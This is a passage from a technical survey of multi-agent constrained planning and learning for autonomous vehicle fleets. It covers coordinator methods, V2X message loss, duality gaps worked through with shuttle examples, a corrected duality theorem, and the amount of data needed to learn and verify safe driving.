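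This result means that no polynomial-time method can solve every team problem, because P and NEXP are known to be different. The hardness of the routing problems in an earlier section depends on the unproven assumption that P and NP are different. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst team problems to take doubly exponential time. A single agent that sees everything can plan in polynomial time. If it has only a partial view, its problem is PSPACE-complete and can be solved in exponential time.

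Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a large square grid, under rules about which types may be neighbours and which type goes in the corner. In the team problem, two positions on the grid are drawn at random and each agent sees one of them, revealed bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile without knowing the other's position. The team loses if the agents name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that break the rules. Any two positions can come up, so the agents can be sure of not losing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty steps are enough to draw the two positions from a grid of about a million squares. If the agents could compare positions, they would only need to name two tiles that fit together.

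With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. Better sensors therefore don't remove the difficulty if the cars can't share what they see. Oliehoek and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. If later rewards are discounted, a planner can approximate the solution by ignoring distant steps, with little error.

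These are worst-case results, and many particular problems are easier. The cars in the previous section that shared only chargers are one example.

### The common-information coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, simplify the search by using what all the agents know. They imagine a coordinator that sees the common observations but not the private ones. At the crossing, the coordinator doesn't know whether there is a pedestrian, so it gives A a prescription, which is a rule for using private information, such as "slow if you see a pedestrian, otherwise go".

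In a single decision at the crossing, each car knows whether the road is wet and has one private yes-or-no observation, so it can face four situations. With two actions, go or slow, each car has 16 possible rules, and the pair has 256 combinations. The coordinator considers wet and dry roads separately. For each road condition, a car has only four possible rules: always go, always slow, slow if "yes" and slow if "no". That makes 16 combinations for a wet road and 16 for a dry one, or 32 in total. The result is still optimal because the rules for wet roads don't affect what happens on dry ones.

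Over several steps, the coordinator keeps a belief about everything it can't see. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) defines this belief as a probability distribution over the state and all the agents' local memories. The team problem then becomes one for a single decision-maker with a partial view, which standard methods can solve by working backwards from the last step. The cars don't need a real coordinator, because each has the common observations and can run the same calculation to find its own prescription.

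The complexity result still applies to this method, because a prescription must specify an action for every private history a car might have. With two private observations and three actions, as in the table, each car has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible prescriptions at the fifth step. Khan and Subramanian conclude that the exact method is generally impossible to implement.

### Why constraints complicate the method

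Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, over a finite number of steps, a team without constraints always has an optimal deterministic joint policy, so the coordinator can choose from a finite list of prescriptions. A team with constraints may have to randomise, as in the merge example.

Suppose the operator allows B to pass a pedestrian at speed on an average of one approach in 100, which would be far too many on a real road. If B gets no information from A and must use a deterministic rule, it has to slow every time, which delays it by three seconds. If it may choose at random, it can keep its speed on one approach in ten. It then passes a pedestrian at speed on 1% of approaches, and its average delay falls to 2.7 seconds.

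A prescription may therefore have to include probabilities, such as "slow with probability 0.9". Since a probability can be any number from 0 to 1, the set of prescriptions is uncountable, so even an infinite list could not contain them all. Khan and Subramanian point out that this makes the coordinator's state space uncountable too, whereas most of the basic theory of constrained decision processes requires a countable one.

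A limit on violations also prevents the coordinator from choosing prescriptions for each case independently. If B uses up its 1% allowance on wet roads, it has none left for dry ones. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for violations lets the coordinator treat the cases separately again, and the next section examines whether such penalties lead to the best joint policy.

Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, show that if the number of possible observations is finite, the coordinator can return to a finite list by picking at random from the deterministic prescriptions at each step. They prove that this can produce exactly the same probabilities of histories and actions as a shared random draw of a complete joint policy at the start. Both methods need shared randomness. One car could make the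 draw and send the result to the others, or all the cars could carry the same list of random numbers.

### Approximate information states

To make planning practical, Khan and Subramanian replace full histories with short summaries called approximate information states. For example, B might record only whether anyone has reported a pedestrian in the last three seconds. This summary has two possible values, which reduces the number of prescriptions at the fifth step from 43 million to nine.

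A useful summary has to meet three conditions:

- The car can update it from the previous summary and the newest data, without storing the full history.
- It predicts the objective cost and each constraint cost almost as well as the full history does.
- It predicts the next observations almost as well, too.

Khan and Subramanian first compress the private histories, which simplifies the prescriptions, and then compress the common history. For given multipliers, they bound how much performance the team loses by using summaries, and this bound shrinks as the prediction errors get smaller.

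Their summaries don't depend on the Lagrange multipliers, which matters because a learning algorithm keeps adjusting them. Suppose a summary only had to predict the combined cost, which is the objective cost (here, delay) plus the multiplier λ times a constraint cost. After one history, the expected delay is 4 and the expected constraint cost is 1. After another, both are 2. When λ is 2, both histories have a combined cost of 6, so the summary could treat them as the same. When λ rises to 3, the combined costs become 7 and 8, and the car needs a new summary that distinguishes them. Predicting each cost separately avoids the need for a new summary when λ changes, although the summary may have to retain more information.

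The bound on the loss still grows with the multipliers, but the multipliers are bounded if some joint policy meets every limit with room to spare. In the merge example from the first section, always waiting takes 12 seconds and leaves the whole half-second allowance unused, while the fastest policy takes 8 seconds. The right multiplier can therefore be at most (12 − 8) / 0.5 = 8, and its actual value was 2.

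Summaries cause a problem when the team randomises. Subramanian, in a talk also titled *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, reports a counterexample in which drawing prescriptions step by step is no longer equivalent to drawing a whole policy at the start, probably because a summary can omit earlier draws. A common draw at the start is still approximately optimal. Khan and Subramanian propose training neural networks to produce the summaries, and a later section covers how well this works.

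### What communication buys

If communication is instant and free, sharing every observation is optimal, a result that Oliehoek and colleagues credit to Pynadath and Tambe. The team can then plan like a single agent with many sensors, which lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. At the crossing, B's average delay falls from 2.7 seconds to 0.3, and B never passes a pedestrian at speed.

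Cars can also communicate through the way they drive. If B's sensors can detect A slowing down, the best joint policy might have A brake earlier than it needs to, as a warning.

The coordinator method still works when cars share information after a fixed delay. Nayyar and colleagues treat everything older than the delay as common information and everything newer as private. Delay makes planning much harder, as well as making the data out of date. With two possible observations and three actions, each car has nine possible prescriptions per step under a one-step delay, 6,561 under a three-step delay, and about 2 × 10¹⁵ under a five-step delay.

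Lost messages are harder to handle, because the cars may no longer agree on what is common information. If A wrongly assumes that B received its warning, the two cars will calculate different prescriptions. B could acknowledge each message, but acknowledgements can also get lost.

### Measurements from connected vehicles

Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured how a real radio link affects shared perception. They drove three cars past a roadside sensor at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, using commercial C-V2X radios, which send data directly between vehicles and roadside equipment. They compared how accurately several methods detected other cars with this link and with an unlimited one. The table shows results for a car receiving data from the other two cars and the roadside unit. Accuracy is mean average precision, scored from 0 to 1, with a lenient standard for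 how closely a detection must match the real car.

| Method | Data shared per frame | Time to send it | Accuracy, unlimited link | Accuracy, real link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.81 | 0.75 |

A car using only its own sensors scored between 0.34 and 0.38. Over the real link, V2VNet scored 0.43 with the roadside unit alone but 0.32 with all three partners, so its outdated data left the car slightly worse off than no shared data. CoSDH, which sends only selected information, kept most of the benefit of sharing. But Wu and colleagues consider even a 0.9-second delay, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 13 m, too long for safety-critical reactions. The dataset so far labels only cars, so these scores don't measure how well the methods would find a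 hidden pedestrian.

A warning about one pedestrian needs much less data. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026) uses 52 bytes as the typical size of the data for one detected object, less than a three-thousandth of what CoSDH sends per frame. Wu and colleagues also tested a reduced data stream that fitted within the radio's capacity. The average delay was only 31 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels about half a metre, but 38% of the data packets were lost, and detection was still less accurate than with an unlimited link.

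The next table applies that loss rate to the crossing, assuming A sends one message per approach reporting whether it sees a pedestrian.

| Messages that reach B | B's rule | Average delay | Passes a pedestrian at speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow at nine approaches in ten, at random | 2.7 s | 1% |
| All | Slow if A reports a pedestrian | 0.3 s | Never |
| 62% | Slow only if A reports a pedestrian | 0.2 s | 3.8% |
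| 62% | Go only if A reports a clear crossing | 1.3 s | Never |

If B takes silence from A to mean that the crossing is clear, it breaks the 1% limit and is less safe than with no radio at all. If B instead assumes that a pedestrian may be there, it stays safe and still saves half the delay. This seems the better default for any safety message, though it means that A must also report when the crossing is clear.

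Repeating the message helps, and European and American standards allow cars to send a new one every 100 milliseconds. If losses were independent, all five messages sent in half a second would fail only 0.8% of the time, and the cautious rule would delay B by little more than 0.3 seconds on average. But real losses probably come in runs. Wu and colleagues found that loss and delay vary as vehicles move, signals interfere and radios compete for the channel. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve* (2026) lists further causes, including that a radio can't receive while it is transmitting. Busy traffic, where cars most need warnings, makes collisions between messages more likely, so warnings may be least reliable there.

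A message that arrives can also be wrong. The sender reports where an object is relative to itself, and the receiver uses the sender's satellite position to place the object on the map. If that position is off by 2 m, a pedestrian will appear 2 m from where she is. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested shared perception on 32 routes, including tests with delays and position errors, and found potential vulnerabilities in key components.

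## Does putting a price on violations lead to the best joint policy?

For a single car, the right penalty on violations generally identifies the best value the car can reach within its limits. For several cars that randomise independently, there may be no such penalty, and the method then computes a value they could reach only with shared randomness.

### The Lagrangian

To price violations, a planner combines the reward and the limits in one formula, the Lagrangian. Chen and colleagues state each limit as a minimum on a safety score:

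$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big[V_k(\pi)-\xi_k\big],\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

Here *V*₀ is the expected discounted reward of the joint policy π, *V*ₖ is the expected discounted total of safety score *k*, and ξₖ is the lowest total allowed. Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier. An upper limit on a cost fits the same formula with a minus sign on both the cost and the limit.

Suppose the planner chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the prices that make *L* as small as possible. If the policy breaks a limit, the opponent can keep raising the price on that limit, so *L* has no lower bound. If the policy meets every limit, setting every price to zero makes *L* as small as possible, which leaves just the reward. The highest value of *L* the planner can secure is therefore the highest reward possible within the limits.

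In the dual problem, the opponent sets the prices first and the planner responds. Going second can only help the planner, so the dual value is never lower than the true optimum. The difference is the duality gap:

$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)-\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)$$

Strong duality means the gap is zero. This matters because algorithms usually work on the dual problem, where for each set of prices the planner only has to solve an ordinary problem without limits.

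The merge example from the first section has no gap. With a price of 0 on closeness, the best policy always squeezes in, and *L* is −8 (a travel time of 8 seconds). The best *L* is −9.5 at a price of 1, −11 at 2, and −10 at 4. The lowest value, −11, matches the 11-second average travel time of the best policy within the limit.

Duality theorems often assume Slater's condition, the previous section's requirement that some policy meet every limit with room to spare. In Khan and Subramanian's version, the condition guarantees that a best set of prices exists. Without it, the price may have to rise forever. Suppose taking a risk *x* saves √*x* seconds and the operator allows no risk at all. At price λ, the best choice still takes a little risk, and its time saved minus the penalty is 1/(4λ). This value approaches the true optimum of zero as λ rises, but no finite price reaches it.

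### Why one car has no gap

The argument for a single car uses its occupation measure, ν, the discounted shares of time that were the unknowns in the first section's linear programme. In the present notation, each total is:

$$V_k(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r_k(s,a)\,\nu_\pi(s,a)$$

The set of occupation measures a single car can achieve is convex, which means any mixture of two members is also a member. If a car tosses a coin before it sets off to choose between two policies, its occupation measure is the average of the two policies' measures. A single policy that randomises as the car drives can achieve the same average.

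The Lagrangian is therefore linear in ν, which ranges over a convex set, and linear in the prices. A standard minimax theorem then shows that it doesn't matter whether ν or the prices are chosen first, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for a central controller that chooses every car's action, because it counts as a single agent.

### What independent choices change

Cars that randomise independently can achieve only some of the occupation measures available to a central controller. For two cars, the extra condition is:

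$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a_1)\,\nu(s,a_2)$$

The terms with fewer arguments are sums over the missing ones, so ν(*s*, *a*₁) is the share of time spent in state *s* while car 1 takes action *a*₁. Dividing both sides by ν(*s*)² gives the usual rule that the probabilities of independent events multiply. Chen and colleagues prove that adding this condition, generalised to any number of cars, makes the optimisation problem equivalent to the original team problem.

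The independence condition is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns together, and it makes the feasible set nonconvex. "Both cars turn left" and "both cars turn right" each satisfy it, because a car that always takes the same action is independent of the other. An equal mixture of the two violates it, because each car turns left half the time, so independence would require both to turn left a quarter of the time, but they do so half the time.

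Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems with this kind of constraint. When every car sees the full state, standard methods can solve problems with either safety limits or independent choices, so the difficulty comes only from combining them.

### Two shuttles and two stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can be positive, using an example small enough to work out by hand. Their example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Here, the agents are two shuttles that each choose stop A or stop B in every round. Passengers need to change from one shuttle to the other, so a round earns 1 if the shuttles meet and 0 if they don't.

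The discount factor is one half, so the first round counts fully and each later round counts half as much as the one before. Two shuttles that always meet earn a total of 2. The operator also requires the expected discounted total of meetings to be at least 1/8 at each stop, A and B.

Let *p* be the probability that the first shuttle chooses A, and *q* the probability that the second does. If they choose independently and use the same probabilities in every round, the problem is:

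$$\max_{p,q}\ 2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18$$

The shuttles meet at A with probability *pq* and at B with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The square roots of these two probabilities add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only when *p* = *q*. The limits require each square root to be at least 1/4. The sum of the two probabilities is largest when the square roots are as unequal as possible, at 1/4 and 3/4. The best independent policy is therefore *p* = *q* = 1/4 or, equivalently, *p* = *q* = 3/4. At *p* = *q* = 1/4, the total is 1/8 at A and 9/8 at B, for a reward of 5/4.

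For the dual problem, the Lagrangian with a price on each stop's minimum is:

$$L=2pq(1+\lambda_A)+2(1-p)(1-q)(1+\lambda_B)-\tfrac18(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$$

This is linear in *p* when *q* is fixed, and the reverse, so some deterministic choice is always among the best. Sending the shuttles to different stops earns nothing, so the best choice is to send both to the stop with the higher price. The maximum is then:

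$$\max_{p,q}L=2+2\max(\lambda_A,\lambda_B)-\tfrac18(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$$

Raising either price, or both, increases this expression, so the opponent minimizes it by setting both prices to zero. The dual value is 2 and the true optimum is 5/4, so the gap is 3/4.

The table compares several ways to run the shuttles.

| How the shuttles choose | Total at A | Total at B | Reward | Meets both limits? |
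|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Each chooses A with probability 1/4 | 1/8 | 9/8 | 5/4 | Yes |
| Both follow one shared fair coin | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Timetable: A in the fourth round, otherwise B | 1/8 | 15/8 | 2 | Yes |

With a shared coin, the shuttles always meet, and each stop gets eight times its minimum. The shuttles can therefore achieve the value that the price method computes, but not if they toss separate coins.

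The last row is not in Chen and colleagues' analysis, which considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, and this example has only one state. If the shuttles can also count rounds, a timetable does as well as the shared coin, without any randomness. A clock that all the cars can read is a kind of common information that a fleet would normally have. But a timetable works only if the same decision comes up repeatedly. If the shuttles choose just once, and must meet at each stop with probability at least 1/16, the best independent policy makes them meet with probability 5/8, while a shared coin ensures that they meet.

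A plot of the shuttles' options, with the total at A on one axis and the total at B on the other, helps explain why no price works. With shared randomness, the achievable points fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). With independent choices, the long side bends towards the origin. Setting prices amounts to sliding a straight line outwards until it last touches the region, with the slope set by the prices. On the bent shape, the line always ends at one of the two tips, which stand for "always A" and "always B". The best independent policy lies on the curve between them, so no prices lead to it.

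### The gap as the value of a shared coin

When every car sees the full state, the duality gap is exactly the reward that a team loses by having no shared randomness. Chen and colleagues show this by comparing independent cars with a central controller:

1. At any fixed prices there are no limits, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Independent cars can follow it as well as a central controller can, so both have the same dual value.
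2. A central controller has no duality gap, so this dual value is also the best reward it can earn within the limits.
3. The gap for independent cars is therefore the controller's best reward minus their own.

Safety limits on a team cause a gap only if every optimal policy of the central controller needs correlated choices. If one of those policies is deterministic, for example, independent cars can copy it without doing worse. An operator can test for a gap by checking whether a shared coin flip would improve the result.

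Private randomness can't replace the shared coin, whether each car tosses its own coin at every step or draws a complete policy before setting off. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian prove that both methods give independent cars the same set of occupation measures.

### How the price algorithm behaves

The price-adjusting method from the first section is a primal-dual algorithm. After finding the best joint policy at the current prices, it changes each price in proportion to the shortfall or surplus, with a step size β:

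$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k-\beta\,[V_k(\pi)-\xi_k]\big\}$$

The version that Chen and colleagues analyse also caps each price, but the cap has no effect here. Suppose both prices start at zero and β is 0.1. The two stops are equally good, and the algorithm happens to send both shuttles to A. Stop B is short by 1/8, so its price rises to 0.0125, while the price at A stays at zero. Stop B is now worth slightly more, so the algorithm sends both shuttles there. Stop A is then short, so its price rises to 0.0125, the price at B falls back to zero, and the shuttles return to A.

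The cycle never ends. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the policy alternated between all-A and all-B, and they prove that every policy the algorithm generates in this example breaks a limit. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the algorithm always sends both shuttles to the same stop.

An operator could choose between the two policies at random, with equal probability. If both shuttles follow the same draw, each stop gets an average total of 1, the reward is 2, and both limits hold on average. If each shuttle draws separately, they meet only half the time and the average reward falls to 1. Averaging the two policies' probabilities has the same effect, since each shuttle then chooses independently.

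Even a shared draw meets the limits only on average. If the shuttles draw once and keep to the result, one stop gets no service in that run. Drawing again every round gives the same averages but spreads the service better. The discounted total at A is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so it misses its minimum in one run in 16. The same is true of B, so in one run in eight, one of the stops falls below its minimum. The timetable meets both minimums in every run, so it is the better choice where one is possible.

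Chen and colleagues also propose a method that uses no prices. In each iteration, it checks the limits in random order. If it finds one that the current policy breaks by more than a set tolerance, each agent adjusts its own policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, each agent adjusts its policy to improve the reward. In the shuttle example, the method came close to *p* = *q* = 1/4 and a reward of 5/4 from five different starting points. It met both limits after about 2,500 iterations.

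This method can fail where prices succeed. Suppose the passengers want to change only at A, so only meetings there earn a reward. The operator requires the shuttles to be together at either stop 90% of the time. Sending both shuttles to A satisfies both the passengers and the operator, and the price algorithm finds this policy in one iteration. If the other method starts with *p* + *q* = 1, as it does when each shuttle picks its stop by tossing a fair coin, then *p* + *q* stays at 1 forever and the shuttles meet at most half the time. Since neither method is always better, a designer might reasonably try both.

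### The disputed theorem

Chen and colleagues' result contradicts a theorem that Khan and Subramanian had published a year earlier. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, first posted in March 2023, stated that strong duality holds for teams with partial views, even though their agents have no shared randomness. Khan and Subramanian also announced strong duality at a conference later that year, in *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*. In a longer paper of July 2023, they used the same theorem to justify a primal-dual learning method.

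The version of the shuttle example in which the shuttles choose only once disproves the theorem. Khan and Subramanian's model covers this case, since the state can change after the first round to one where the shuttles' choices no longer matter. The costs are bounded, as the theorem requires. Slater's condition also holds, because if each shuttle flips its own fair coin, they meet at each stop with probability 1/4, above the required 1/16. Yet the dual value is 1 and the best independent policy achieves 5/8. The repeated version doesn't disprove the theorem, because the agents in the model can use their whole history and so could follow the timetable.

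The error is in the proof's convexity step. The minimax theorem that Khan and Subramanian use requires a cost that is convex in the policy, meaning that a mixture of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. They let each agent draw its policy at random before the start, independently of the others, and correctly show that this adds nothing to what the agents could already do. They then argue that the expected cost is convex because the expected cost under a mixture of two probability distributions is the average of the two expected costs.

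That fact holds for any two distributions, but mixing two policies in which the shuttles choose independently does not usually give another such policy. For the shuttles, the equal mixture of "both A" and "both B" is the shared coin, which the theorem excludes. The planner could keep the choices independent by averaging each shuttle's probabilities separately, but then the cost is not convex. The shuttles always meet under "both A" and "both B", but only half the time under the averaged policy.

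The April 2025 revision still states the theorem for independent agents and contains this step. But in *On Equivalence*, first posted the same month, Khan and Subramanian write that independent randomisation generally gives a non-convex set of occupation measures, so strong duality may fail. They cite Chen and colleagues' example, among others. By August 2026, when Subramanian gave a talk on the work, Khan and Subramanian had their own counterexample, in which agents that mix independently have a non-zero duality gap. They had also proved that the gap disappears when agents mix jointly, using shared randomness to draw a complete joint policy. *On Equivalence* refers readers to Khan's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan for the duality results.

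The two groups now seem to agree, and much of the 2023 work still holds. If the agents may draw their policies jointly, the set of permitted mixtures is convex and the faulty step becomes valid. They can do this without sharing their observations. At the pedestrian crossing in the previous section, cars A and B could use the same random number to select a pair of policies, and each would still act only on its own observations. However, the 2023 theorem doesn't guarantee anything for learning methods in which cars act without shared randomness.

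Finding the best probabilities for a shared draw from a finite list of deterministic joint policies is a linear programme, much like the master problem in column generation. With *K* limits, some optimal solution uses at most *K* + 1 of the policies, so a fleet with three limits on averages would need to store at most four joint plans and a shared rule for choosing among them.

### When independent choices are enough

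Independent choices lose nothing if two conditions hold: each car's state depends only on its own actions, and every reward and cost is a sum of separate terms for each car. Each total then depends only on the cars' individual occupation measures:

$$V_k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\sum_{s_i,a_i}r_{k,i}(s_i,a_i)\,\nu_i(s_i,a_i)$$

No term involves two cars at once, so correlation between the cars does not affect the totals. If a central controller correlates their choices, each car can reproduce its own occupation measure with its own policy, and every total stays the same. Each car's set of occupation measures is convex, and the cars can choose from their sets separately, so the combined set is convex too. The argument for one car therefore applies to the whole fleet.

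This is why prices work for the average limits on shared resources that de Nijs studies. Suppose two cars share one charger, and each plugs in with probability one half. The average demand is one car, whether each car tosses its own coin or a single toss decides which of them plugs in.

A limit on the probability of overload is different, because that probability isn't a sum of one term per car. If each car flips its own coin, the probability that both arrive at once is the product of their separate probabilities, which is a quarter. If they take turns, it is zero. Collision costs can't be split into one term per car either, because a collision depends on where two cars are at the same moment.

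A collision cost doesn't always cause a gap. If car A always goes first at a junction, the cars never conflict and don't need a shared coin. But suppose the operator also requires each car to get a clear run, meaning it goes while the other holds back, on at least 16% of occasions. Then neither car can always go first, because the other would never get a clear run. If the cars choose independently, they conflict least often when each goes with probability 0.2. Each then gets a clear run 16% of the time, both go at once 4% of the time, and neither goes the remaining 64%. With a shared coin, the cars never conflict and each gets a clear run half the time. The price method gives a conflict rate of zero, which cars choosing independently can't achieve under this requirement.

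A traffic light solves this problem much as the shared coin does, by giving all the drivers a signal they can see. Connected cars could use a clock and a rule such as "north–south traffic goes first in even-numbered seconds", but they must agree on the time and both recognise the situation the rule applies to.

### A stronger version of Slater's condition

In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu claim that strong duality holds under a stricter version of Slater's condition. They study potential games, where agents may have different rewards but one common function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. A team with a single shared reward is a special case. All agents share one limit on a cost that depends on everyone's actions.

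Their condition is that each agent must be able to bring the shared cost below the limit by some margin, whatever policies the others follow. To check it, they have each agent in turn play a game against all the others combined, in which the agent tries to minimise the cost and the others try to maximise it. This condition is hard to meet on a road because, as an earlier section noted, even a stationary car can be hit by a driver who doesn't stop.

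Feng and colleagues' agents use independent policies, as Chen and colleagues' agents do. Feng and colleagues define a joint policy as a collection of individual policies, and they explicitly require a product policy in their definition of an equilibrium. Their proof of strong duality relies on the set of occupation measures being convex, which they assert in the appendix without proof. Chen and colleagues showed that this set is not always convex when policies are independent.

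The stricter condition does not close the gap. In one example, two shuttles can each run or stay at the depot. The reward for a round is 2 if both run, 1 if both stay and 0 if only one runs. A round uses one unit of road space if both run, and average use may be at most a quarter of a unit. Either shuttle can reduce use to zero by staying, whatever the other does, so the condition holds.

With a shared random draw, both shuttles can run in one round in four and both stay in the rest, which earns an average of 1.25. If each independently runs half the time, both still run in a quarter of rounds, but the average reward is 0.75 because in half the rounds one runs while the other stays. The best independent policy is for both always to stay, which earns 1. The dual value is 1.25, so the gap is 0.25 per round.

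The condition does support a narrower result. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, for which strong duality holds. This suits Feng and colleagues' aim of finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that no agent can improve on by changing its own policy alone. A fleet operator wants the best joint policy, and an equilibrium can fall short of it. At the narrow bridge in the previous section, the slower arrangement was also an equilibrium, because neither car could improve the outcome by changing only its own policy.

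## How much experience does a fleet need to learn safe behaviour?

The planning methods described so far start from a model of each action's effects. A fleet that learns has to discover those effects by driving, in simulation or on the road. For an operator, a problem is learnable if the fleet can realistically collect enough data to find a joint policy that meets the limits and comes close to the best one. Sample complexity is the number of observed steps or trips needed to guarantee a result within a given error.

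Four things increase the experience a fleet needs to learn safe behaviour: accidents are rare, the other cars change their behaviour while each car learns, it is unclear from a shared violation which car caused it, and the fleet can do harm while it trains.

### Penalties for rare accidents

The usual way to teach a learning program to avoid accidents is to give each accident a large negative reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show why this works badly when accidents are very rare. They consider a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, that ends in an accident with probability *p*. An accident earns a reward of −*r*, and any other outcome earns a reward between −1 and 1.

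Accidents lower the average reward by *pr*. Suppose a reckless policy gains 0.1 per trip by overtaking more often, and has an accident on one trip in a million. If *r* is 1,000, accidents cost it only 0.001 per trip, so the program will prefer to be reckless. To outweigh any possible gain from recklessness, *r* has to be larger than 1/*p*, or a million here. But the variance of the reward is then very large:

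$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+(1-p)\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2$$

With *r* at a million, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation is 1,000, although the reward for almost every trip is between −1 and 1. Estimating the reckless policy's average reward to within a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 million trips. If the program adjusts its policy after every 1,000 trips, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no accident and so show no penalty for recklessness. The remaining batch has an average reward of about −1,000, which makes the program change its policy drastically.

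A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They also note that a program needs an average of 1/*p* trips to see one accident, which is a billion trips if *p* is one in a billion. Per-step limits can run into the same problem. Kushwaha and colleagues describe encoding such a limit by sending every violation to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, so a violation is again a rare event with a huge negative reward.

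The argument is weaker if the program can also learn from events more common than accidents. If near approaches are a thousand times as frequent, the program needs far fewer trips to learn from a penalty on them. A simulator can also generate dangerous scenes on purpose. But these methods work only if the policy that best avoids near approaches, or simulated danger, also best avoids real accidents, which is hard to check without a lot of real driving.

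Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove collision avoidance from the learning problem. Their program learns only "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns these into a path under hard safety constraints. A later section covers how much such arrangements can guarantee.

### Three million trips without a violation

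Even after a fleet has learned a safe policy, showing that it is safe takes a lot of driving. Suppose the fleet completes *n* trips without a violation. If the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

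To show with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below one in a million trips, a fleet needs about 3 million trips without a violation. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one violation occurs, the fleet needs about 4.7 million trips in total. A thousand cars that each make 20 trips a day would complete 3 million trips in 150 days. To show a rate below one in a billion, they would need about 410 years without a violation.

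A policy that is safer than required can easily fail this test. If its true violation rate is one in two million trips, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3 million trips without a violation is 22%. The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and that the policy stays the same. A fleet that keeps learning keeps changing its policy, so strictly speaking its earlier trips are evidence about a policy it no longer uses.

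### Teammates who are also learning

A single car that learns among other cars treats them as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this treatment is exact if the other agents' policies are fixed, but fails if those agents are also learning, because the probabilities the car is trying to learn then change during training (non-stationarity).

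Suppose car A gets a reward of 1 if it goes alone at a merge, −10 if both cars go and 0 if it holds back. If car B goes with probability *q*, going is worth 1 − 11*q* to A on average, so A should go only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Early in training, B goes 5% of the time, and A learns from 10,000 merges that going is worth 0.45. B learns the same thing about A and starts going 20% of the time. After another 1,000 merges, A's estimate of *q* from all 11,000 is only 6.4%, so going still appears to be worth 0.3 when it is actually worth −1.2.

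One remedy is to let only some of the cars learn at a time. In their simulated demonstration, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided the cars into two groups. One group learned while the other's policy stayed fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. Another remedy is to use a central controller that sees the full state and chooses every car's action. There is then only one learner, and Garrido-Merchán recommends ordinary single-agent methods. The difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of cars, as it does in route planning.

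### Who caused the violation?

When the fleet receives one shared penalty for safety violations, each car's learning algorithm must estimate how much of it that car's actions caused (credit assignment). Suppose 20 cars each cause a violation on 10% of trips, independently, and each car receives only the fleet's total. The variance of the total is 20 times that of one car's violations, so detecting whether a change in one car's driving helped takes about 20 times as many trips as it would with a separate count for that car.

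Violations cannot be counted separately for each car when it takes two cars to cause one. Suppose A and B both enter a gap that has room for one. A learning program could calculate what would have happened if A had held back, and attribute the difference to A. There would have been no violation, so A gets the full blame, but the same calculation also gives B the full blame.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the blame so that the shares add up to the actual cost. Each car's share is the average cost it adds when the cars join one at a time, taken over every possible order. A and B each get half the blame, even if A had right of way. Twenty cars can join in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Garrido-Merchán notes that learning programs therefore estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders, which adds noise to each car's data.

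### Guarantees for the price method

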